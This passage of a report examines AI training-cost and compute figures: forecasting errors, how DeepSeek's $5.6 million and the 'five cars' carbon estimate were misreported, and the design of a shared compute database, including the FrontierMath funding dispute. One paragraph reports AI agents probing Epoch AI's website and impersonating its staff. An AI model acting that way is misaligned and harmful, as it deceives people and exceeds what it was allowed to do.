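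But public information could have supported a higher forecast. In early 2022, Sevilla and colleagues reported that the training compute of ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then found that price-performance doubled every 2.5 years. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in price-performance gives spending growth of about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of the largest run would have grown from the $10 million that the forecasters cited to about $240 million by the end of 2024. Sevilla and colleagues' slower trend for large-scale models gives $46 million, which is still above the superforecasters' $35 million.

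Many forecasters knew that compute had been growing fast but didn't believe the growth would continue. This is probably the most important explanation for their low forecasts, because it appears throughout their written reasons and would lower the forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050. Their doubts seem to have been specific to AI, where several arguments for a slowdown were circulating at the time. The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was.

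The experts may have moved towards the superforecasters out of deference to their record of being right, and some readers of the results have suspected groupthink. But the experts may instead have found the arguments for a stall convincing, and the movement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Neither explains why the superforecasters' forecasts started so low. A lack of attention might, since one team described the group answering its price question as small, with few arguments and erroneous inputs.

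Unclear wording probably affected the spending forecasts less than the price forecasts. "Spent on compute" could refer to any of several definitions of training cost, but even the lowest figure for GPT-4, its amortized cost of $40 million, is above the median forecast of $35 million, so the median was too low under every definition. The price of a billion FLOP/s on an A100, however, differs about 16-fold depending on the number format and circuits used.

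Wording clearly affected other answers in the tournament. About 26% of superforecasters thought artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had at least an even chance of arriving by 2070. But 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072, a difference that two extra years can hardly explain. The superforecasters also gave a 3.75% chance of 15% economic growth by 2070 and a 3% chance by 2100. Those figures can't both describe the same belief, because growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100.

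The effect of data gaps on these forecasts can only be inferred, because no experiment appears to have randomly assigned better reference data to some of the forecasters. The best evidence comes from the team with the outdated Wikipedia article, whose members answered the same question from different sources. But they chose their own sources, and someone who looks for newer chip prices may also be more careful in other ways and might have forecast better even with the old article.

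In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced a longitudinal panel of experts on AI progress, who answer questions repeatedly. Karger compares this to surveys of inflation forecasts, which economists have run since the 1960s. A panel can show whether people raise their forecasts after a new dataset or cost estimate appears, but other news between two rounds could have the same effect. To isolate the effect of the data, the organisers could show a price or spending series to a randomly chosen part of the panel before everyone answers the same question.

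## How single cost figures reached the public

Most people learn what AI costs from a single number in a news story. Two of these numbers can be traced from the original paper to the headlines. A 2019 estimate of the carbon emissions from a one-off search for a better model design turned into the claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars. In January 2025, journalists treated the Chinese company DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for one training run as the cost of developing its model.

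Readers took DeepSeek's figure for the cost of the whole development, when it covered only the final training run. They made the opposite mistake with the carbon figure, which covered a piece of development work that they took for ordinary training. Researchers studied both cases because the figures became famous, so the cases show how an error spreads but not how common such errors are.

### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

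The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts 119,000, and post-training 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get a training cost of $5.576 million.

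DeepSeek's total is based on cloud rental prices. The same run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch AI uses for H100 rentals in 2024. DeepSeek states directly after the total that it covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The abstract is easier to misread because it gives the chip-hours for the model's "full training" without mentioning the exclusions.

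DeepSeek's cost figure passes a simple check, though some readers suspected the company had understated it. The counting method gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over the pretraining hours, that is 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, which is the same as the H100's. This is within the usual range for large runs, although DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format.

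*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% less than DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is much further from DeepSeek's figure because it implies a price of about $1.16 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* also finds it implausible that DeepSeek underreported the training cost.

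The fairest comparison for DeepSeek's figure is another final training run priced at the same hourly rate. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, and judges its performance comparable to DeepSeek-V3's or worse. At $2 an hour, that run would cost $62 million, 11 times DeepSeek's figure. The compute of the two runs differs by almost the same factor, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP against 3.3 × 10²⁴. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama used all 405 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek's saving therefore came mainly from doing less arithmetic per token, rather than more arithmetic per chip-hour.

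The figure was also closer to the existing trend than it seemed. GPT-4's final training run, two years earlier, cost about $79 million at cloud prices. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year. Two years at that rate would cut $79 million to about $5 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

### What the press and investors made of it

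DeepSeek published the figure in December 2024, a month before the sell-off in Nvidia's shares. In January it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and its chatbot became the top-rated free app in Apple's US store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares closed at $118.51, down from $142.62 on Friday. The fall of almost 17% erased $593.7 billion of market value, a one-day record for any company, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*.

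Channels TV's *Nvidia loses nearly $600bn in value as Chinese AI firm jolts shares* (2025) reported that DeepSeek "said it spent only $5.6 million developing its model", and compared this with the billions that American technology companies had invested in AI. This compared the rental value of one training run with the investments of whole companies. Kahn (2025) wrote more carefully in Fortune that DeepSeek's models appeared to rival the best American ones after training at a fraction of the cost.

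Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* also attributes the number to the wrong model. It gives the $6 million and 2,048 chips as DeepSeek's claim about R1, but both figures are for V3. Patel and colleagues point out that the R1 paper didn't disclose any compute. R1 needed V3's training plus an unknown amount of reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

Academic reviews repeated the figure with comparisons that are hard to interpret. *LLMs4All* (2025) compares it with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with about $100 million for GPT-4o, a later model. Neither review specifies which costs the OpenAI figure includes. The GPT-4 range happens to contain the cloud-price estimate, so that comparison is roughly fair, but readers can't tell this from the review.

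It is hard to say how much of Nvidia's fall came from the misreading. Investors could have seen the figure in December, but R1 and the attention it received came in January. Even someone who understood the $5.6 million correctly might have concluded that developers would need fewer chips. Patel and colleagues argued that cheaper training would instead lead companies to build more, and noted that the new models were already affecting H100 and H200 prices. Epoch AI's data support their argument so far, showing that chip sales have kept growing. Better records of training costs couldn't have settled in advance whether cheaper training would raise or lower demand for chips.

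### A correction that went too far

Four days after the crash, Patel and colleagues at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated how much DeepSeek had spent as a company. They believed it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and the weaker H20s. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two use them for trading and serving users as well as research and training.

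The table sets these estimates beside two rough calculations that use ratios from earlier sections.

| Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Final training of V3 at rental prices | DeepSeek's chip-hours and an assumed price |
| $22–56 million | Research computing, if it was 4 to 10 times the final run | Ratios that Denain and Wu found at three other companies |
| About $120 million | Buying a cluster of 2,048 chips | H100 price of $30,000, doubled for servers and networking |
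| Over $500 million | Hardware spending over the company's history | Patel and colleagues' lower bound |
| About $1.6 billion | Servers for the whole fleet | Patel and colleagues' estimate |
| $944 million | Operating the fleet | Patel and colleagues' estimate |

The training run used only about 0.6% of the chip-hours that 50,000 chips could provide in a year, so the $1.6 billion measures something different from the $5.6 million and doesn't replace it. Patel and colleagues compared citing the $5.6 million to quoting one item from a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. But TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* presented their work as proof that training costs "range in the billions not millions". If the second row of the table is about right, this error was larger than the original one, because $1.6 billion overstates the cost of V3's research computing at least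 28-fold, while $5.6 million understates it 4- to 10-fold.

The figure's source can also get lost. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on automated research tools, gives an example of an AI fact-checker checking a claim about V3's cost. The fact-checker correctly objects that the claim says 2,788 million chip-hours instead of 2.788 million. It then calls the $5.6 million a "community-derived estimate" that isn't in DeepSeek's paper, although it appears there twice. The human reviewer approved the verdict, and *DeepResearchEval* presents it as a correct example.

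Better reference data would have helped with some of this. A table of final runs at one rental price would have let journalists compare DeepSeek's figure with Llama's $62 million instead of the billions spent across the industry. If DeepSeek had published its research spending, TweakTown would have had a better number than the value of the whole fleet. But the main misreading occurred even though DeepSeek had stated what its figure excluded and the technology newsletter Stratechery pointed out the exclusions to its readers. A database with the same note would have helped only those who read it.

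### The estimate behind the "five cars"

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, wanted language researchers to pay attention to the money and energy their models used. They measured the power that several models drew during short training runs and took the full training times from the original papers. Their calculation was:

*energy (kWh) = hours × power (watts) × 1.58 ÷ 1,000*

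*emissions (pounds of CO₂) = energy × 0.954*

The 1.58 adds cooling and other overhead at an average data centre, and the 0.954 reflects the average American electricity supply.

Strubell and colleagues' most expensive example was a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used such a search to find the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient version of the transformer, and reported 979 million training steps. A large transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 chips, so Strubell and colleagues calculated 979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84, or 274,120 hours on eight chips. From this they estimated emissions of 626,155 pounds, or 284 metric tons. The comparison to five cars comes from an average car's lifetime emissions of about 126,000 pounds, including fuel.

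Google actually used its own TPUs, and the paper gives a separate estimate for those. That estimate starts from the smaller "base" transformer, which needed ten hours on a TPU for 300,000 steps. It has no carbon figure because TPU power consumption was not public.

| | Estimate for GPUs | Estimate for TPUs | Google's later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model in the search | Large | Base | Base |
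| Time | 274,120 hours on eight P100s | 32,623 TPU-hours | 32,633 TPU-hours |
| Cloud-price cost | $0.9–3.2 million | $44,000–147,000 | Not stated |
| Emissions | 284 tons | None | 3.2 tons |

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives Google's figures. The group, which included everyone who had designed the search, found that the 284-ton estimate was 88 times too high. Most of the error came from overestimating the size of the task. To save money, the search had used the base model, which cuts the cost of each step 2.3-fold, and had processed one-eighth as much text per step. Together these differences made the GPU estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of about five came from the TPUs' greater efficiency and a data centre with 10% overhead instead of 58%.

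Google stood to benefit from a low number, and outsiders can't check its power measurements. But the factor of 18.7 depends on details that anyone can look up in the original paper about the search. Patterson and colleagues, some of whom had written that paper, admitted that these details were scattered across several subsections. Strubell also made suggestions for the correction, and her TPU estimate had the hours right.

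Strubell and colleagues had no published figure for a TPU's power draw in 2019. Google later measured it at 208 watts, including the TPU's share of the server. With that number, Strubell and colleagues' formula gives about 4.6 tons for their TPU estimate, within a factor of 1.5 of Google's result. If they had known the power draw, they could have published a nearly correct carbon figure without knowing anything about Google's data centre.

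### How far the estimate and the correction travelled

The paper's opening table listed the search under "Training one model (GPU)", which made it look like ordinary training. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-authored, reports that one of the researchers shared a table with the five-car estimate on Twitter, and that MIT Technology Review and Forbes picked it up. People then repeated the estimate as if it applied to training AI models in general.

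Researchers made the same mistake. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 more than 1,000 papers had cited the study for the carbon emissions of AI models. Some of these papers, including *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* by Thompson and colleagues at MIT, assumed that every user of the Evolved Transformer had to repeat the search. Training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer took 120 TPU-hours and cost $40. Its carbon emissions were 2.4 kilograms, about 1/120,000 of the headline figure.

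The same papers put the training cost at millions of dollars, so the mistake could have distorted cost forecasts as well as carbon figures. Patterson and colleagues also link the 2019 study to a magazine article's projection that a future model would cost $100 billion to train.

Specialist papers sometimes gave better figures. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of Google's search at up to $150,000. That matches Strubell and colleagues' TPU estimate, so the paper's readers got a reasonable figure without needing the correction.

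The five-car claim kept spreading after the correction. Luccioni and colleagues found it in nine of 100 news articles that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption" in April 2025, four years after Google published its figures. They criticise its use as a general figure, but they also restate the 284 tons without mentioning that it was 88 times too high.

More of the sampled articles, just over half, gave an even less reliable figure of 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request, or ten times the energy of a Google search. That number combines a remark by Alphabet's chairman, who had no connection with OpenAI, with Google's 2009 estimate for a search. Only 5% of the articles called for caution or more transparency. The sample covers only one search phrase, so these percentages don't describe AI reporting in general.

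They also show what journalists wrote, not what readers believed. The Forecasting Research Institute's public sample doesn't show what readers believed either, because its score covers forecasts on many subjects rather than beliefs about AI costs.

Clearer records of the search's model size and the TPUs' power would probably have prevented the 88-fold error, but they wouldn't have stopped people from applying the result to every model. Even the correct figure of 3.2 tons would have been more than 1,000 times too high for training the Evolved Transformer once in the ordinary way. The five-car figure is now far too low for the largest models. Patterson and colleagues estimate 552 tons for GPT-3, nearly ten cars, and Meta reports 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 family, about 200 cars.

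## One shared repository or several

When Epoch AI opened its data hub in 2024, it wanted a central place for its own databases. Many other people now treat it as the common source of compute data, although forecasters never agreed on a standard. The argument for having one shared repository has five premises:

1. Common definitions make different series comparable.
2. One careful audit can replace many separate ones.
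3. Users can see when and why a figure changed.
4. Outsiders can check the inputs to a forecast.
5. People who write forecasting questions can name in advance the source that will settle the answer.

If all five hold, one repository would give forecasters better data for less work than several would. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but different people have made parts of it.

### How well the premises hold up

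In a 2021 appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim, one of Sevilla's co-authors, called for machine-readable data on compute trends, hardware performance and algorithmic efficiency. He asked which models such a dataset should include and which measures of hardware performance are most informative. He described his list of questions as "not a research agenda or anything close to it" and didn't propose who should keep the data.

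Heim also complained that existing compute estimates used different methods, depending on what each developer had published. An earlier part of *Transformative AI and Compute* lists what he wanted developers to disclose: FLOP, number format, chips and networking, software, approximate spending and, ideally, utilization. He suggested a software plugin that would show researchers their compute use during training, and thought leading conferences could require these figures.

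Most of this information is still missing. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the fields in its model database, covers 3,731 models. Of these, 38% have a figure for training compute, 23% for the number of chips, 15% for training time and 6% for cost. Only 63 models have a figure for the preferred measure of utilization. Merging databases wouldn't fill many of these gaps.

Even a single institution can define a term inconsistently. Epoch AI defines frontier models as the top ten by training compute at release in its overview, but as the top five in its field guide. A forecaster who reads only one of these pages could misunderstand which models a trend covers. Forecasters who share definitions must still choose how to analyze the data. Sevilla and colleagues got doubling times ranging from 3.7 to 5.7 months from one dataset by changing which years they included.

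Sharing an audit could save a lot of work. If checking a compute estimate takes half an hour, checking all 1,429 in the database would take one person about 18 weeks. Five groups doing this separately would need about 90 person-weeks in total. But Epoch AI asks users to report mistakes by email, so one user can't easily see which values another has already questioned.

Writers of forecasting questions already rely on Epoch AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and gives Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 as background. A question on Manifold, a prediction market site, asks how much compute will go into the first model to reach ASL-3, a risk level defined by Anthropic. Its author plans to follow the method in Epoch AI's most recent report if people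 disagree about how to estimate the FLOP.

Under this rule, a change in Epoch AI's method could alter the answer after people have placed their bets. Naming one edition of the data would prevent that, but the answer could still be wrong. If Epoch AI estimates 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model and rates the figure Confident, the true value could be as high as 2.4 × 10²⁷. A question about passing 10²⁷ would resolve as "no" even if a developer had passed it. Forecasters would then be rewarded for predicting Epoch AI's estimate rather than the actual compute.

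A shared source could at least standardise units. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) uses petaFLOPS-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while a related question on the same site uses FLOP. Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. The conversion is simple but easy to get wrong, and a reader of Heim's appendix pointed out a mistake in his explanation of the unit.

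### A precedent from other technologies

Pooled data lets researchers test forecasting methods across many technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used the Santa Fe Institute's public Performance Curve Database to test six formulas for predicting costs. The data covered 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. One formula, a general form of Moore's law, assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Another, Wright's law, assumes that they fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

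Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, used it to forecast later years, and measured the error. They repeated this for many starting years and all 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law did almost as well. A formula by Nordhaus, which combined the two laws, fitted past costs well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

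The pooled data also showed how quickly errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom in 2020 and 27 times the bottom in 2030.

A compute repository would allow the same test of training-compute forecasts, but only if it kept its old editions. If Epoch AI has since corrected its estimates for 2020 models, a hindcast from 2020 that uses today's file relies on information nobody had then, and would probably make the forecasting method look more accurate than it was.

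AI chip data would also have trouble meeting the database's entry rules. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, and a unit whose meaning stayed the same. Epoch AI's chip sales data start in 2022, and the meaning of a chip's peak speed has changed as number formats have changed.

Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that their datasets "almost certainly contain significant measurement and estimation errors". They relied on having many independent datasets, so that the errors would be random rather than biased in one direction. Compute estimates are more likely to share errors, because Epoch AI makes many of them using similar assumptions about utilization.

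Most of the cost data are still available in Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*, which takes them from a 2016 paper by Farmer and Lafond. The page was last updated in December 2023, but no one added new figures to the collection, so its series end in 2013.

### The risks of relying on one maintainer

If everyone uses the same repository, one mistake by its maintainer can enter every forecast. The maintainer only has to find and fix the error once, whereas the maintainers of five separate repositories would each have to do so, but the correction only reaches people who download the data again.

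Copies can also introduce mistakes. DataHub, a site that re-hosts open datasets, says its March 2026 copy of Epoch AI's file has about 21,000 entries, more than five times as many as Epoch AI lists. At 5.72 megabytes, the file would have only about 270 bytes per entry. That is too little for records that often include a paper's abstract, so DataHub probably counted lines of text instead of models.

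When several sources copy the same estimate, their agreement can look like independent confirmation, even when a chart credits Epoch AI, as Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI models by domain since 2017* does. If three groups independently estimated a model's compute, each to within a factor of 3, the geometric mean of their estimates would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.9 (3^(1/√3)), while three copies of one estimate would still be accurate only to within a factor of 3. To get this benefit, a repository would have to store competing values for the same model. It could also pay a second team to estimate a sample of models without seeing the existing figures.

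A repository can close if its funding ends or its owner loses interest, as Meta did with Papers With Code. An open licence lets others save the data, but someone still has to pay to add new models. Epoch AI's large grant in October 2026 makes a sudden closure unlikely, but it still depends on one funder.

A single site is also an obvious target for tampering. Epoch AI reports three events in October 2026, involving a company called Trajectory Labs, in which AI agents probed its website and impersonated its staff. The agents didn't access any private data. Public files are hard to destroy because many people have copies, but a false value could spread before anyone noticed. Dated copies would make the false value easier to find.

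A repository can't include figures that developers keep secret, and most figures recorded under compute-reporting laws aren't public either. It can still record an upper limit on a developer's compute, based on the chips the developer has. It can also note whether a figure is missing because the developer withheld it or because no one has tried to estimate it, so that researchers know where more work could help.

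### The FrontierMath dispute

Companies that pay a maintainer might influence its data, or appear to. Epoch AI faced this problem in January 2025 over FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems it had created to test AI models. OpenAI had reported that its o3 model solved just over 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The public then learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark (Fortune, 2025). An Epoch AI contractor complained online that mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

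Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to nearly all the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems or reveal OpenAI's role. It asked for permission to reveal that role before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, and received it before OpenAI announced o3. Even then, it didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, but many of them never learned this.

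As a safeguard, Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still see the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Other developers wouldn't have that advantage. Romer was right that withholding only the solutions makes cheating more expensive but still possible. However, he gave no evidence that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model independently.

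Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It now lists its paid work for OpenAI, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, but says it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

The compute database is less vulnerable than a benchmark, because a developer can't raise a model's test score by seeing compute estimates early. Developers still have reasons to care about the estimates. An estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, may lead people to ask whether the model's developer is complying with state laws on models of that size. A company could also offer Epoch AI confidential figures on condition that Epoch not reveal their source. The figures might improve the estimate, but outsiders couldn't check it, so a repository should either refuse such terms or mark the value as based on confidential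 information.

### Four ways to organise the data

A database run by one institution, like Epoch AI's, has paid staff who can keep it current and apply the same rules to every entry. But everyone who uses it inherits the same errors, and it depends on funders.

In a federation, several groups would keep their own datasets but use common identifiers for models, chips and developers, so that software could combine the files. This would preserve independent estimates, and the project could continue if it lost one member. But someone would have to maintain the identifiers. Epoch AI identifies each model by its best-known name, which can cause mismatches between datasets. For example, Meta's technical report calls its largest 2024 model Llama 3 405B, while the AI Index calls it Llama 3.1 405B, so software that matched exact names would count it twice.

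A statistical office could require companies to report their compute and publish only totals. The EU's AI Office can already request training compute from developers, so it might be able to do something similar. But there are so few companies at the frontier that one of them could subtract its own figure from a total and learn a good deal about its rivals. Governments can also help without collecting confidential data. OpenEI's *Transparent Cost Database* presents the US Department of Energy's cost estimates for energy technologies in a public forum where users can compare them with other published estimates.

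The fourth design is a public file that many people contribute to, with a record of every change. Programmers do this with Git, which stores each change with its author, date and a short explanation. *We need Git for AI Timelines*, a 2026 forum post, proposes using Git for forecasts and criticises the quarterly updates of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones. In early 2026, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for AI that can automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. About half of the change came from a lower requirement for the milestone, and the post objects that the only reason he gave was that a new model had "impressed" him.

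Under the proposal, each forecaster would keep a file with a probability distribution for an agreed milestone and explain every update. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this differed from the project's existing practice by putting many forecasters on one platform and making small updates more frequent. The member said the project could update more often on its own website but was wary of committing to something that might be "a pain".

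The proposal concerns forecasts, but it would suit compute data even better, because someone revising a compute estimate can usually point to a new document or a corrected calculation, while a forecaster may change their mind because of a general impression. The concern about effort applies to both, as EFF found when updates to its collection stopped.

The most practical arrangement would combine paid staff with a public record of changes. Epoch AI or a similar institution would maintain the data, publish every edition, give each model a permanent identifier and list competing estimates next to its own. This would not require a merger or a new law. The maintainer would still depend on its funders, but outsiders could see whether any values changed after it signed a contract with a developer.

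### A sample record

Epoch AI uses Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, as the example in its field guide. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s for this model. With an assumed utilization of 40%, the hardware method gives:

1,720,320 × 3,600 seconds × 3.1184 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the counting method gives:

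6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The midpoint is 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows how a shared repository could record it.

| Field | Entry for Llama 2 70B | Confusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, pretraining only | Using the 3.3 million chip-hours for the whole Llama 2 family, which would nearly double the hardware estimate |
| Range | 2.7 × 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, from the "Confident" label | Treating an outside estimate as exact |
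| Method | Midpoint of the hardware and counting estimates; 40% utilization assumed | Mistaking an assumption for a measurement |
| Source | Meta's paper for the inputs; Epoch AI for the calculation | Counting a copy on another site as a second estimate |
| Date | Model released 18 July 2023; date of the estimate to be added | Assuming that the estimate is as old as the model |
| Cost definition | $1.1 million in 2023 dollars, amortized hardware plus energy | Comparing it with the roughly $31 million needed to buy 1,000 installed A100s |
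| Revision history | Old value, new value, date, editor and reason for each change | Mistaking a correction for growth in compute |

The method field would keep users from mistaking a calculated utilization for a measured one, an error that is otherwise hard to notice. The field guide gives a utilization of 0.4191975017 for this model, which is exactly 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP divided by what the chips could have done at a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI evidently calculated it from the compute estimate, which partly depends on an assumed utilization of 40%. Someone who used the database to find a typical utilization would therefore get a figure that partly reflects Epoch AI's assumption.

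Dates can also look more precise than they are. When Epoch AI knows only the year of a model's release, it enters 1 July. The true date could be up to six months earlier or later, and if compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 2.2 in six months. The record should therefore note whether the day and month are known.

Epoch AI lists the cost as $1,102,561.19, but the 90% interval that Cottier and colleagues give for such estimates would put it between about $330,000 and $4.4 million. *Data Dictionary*, the documentation for a small project that uses Epoch AI's data, adds a rating for cost figures: high if the record includes an upfront cost, medium if it has only a cloud cost, and low if it has only a headline figure. Stating which kind of cost each figure represents is more useful than a rating, because upfront and cloud costs measure different things.

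If Epoch AI later decided to use only the counting method, the revision history would show the change from 8.1 × 10²³ to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and the reason for it. Forecasters could see that the estimate had risen by less than 4% because the method changed, and that the cost should stay at $1.1 million because it depends on the chip-hours Meta reported, not on the FLOP estimate.
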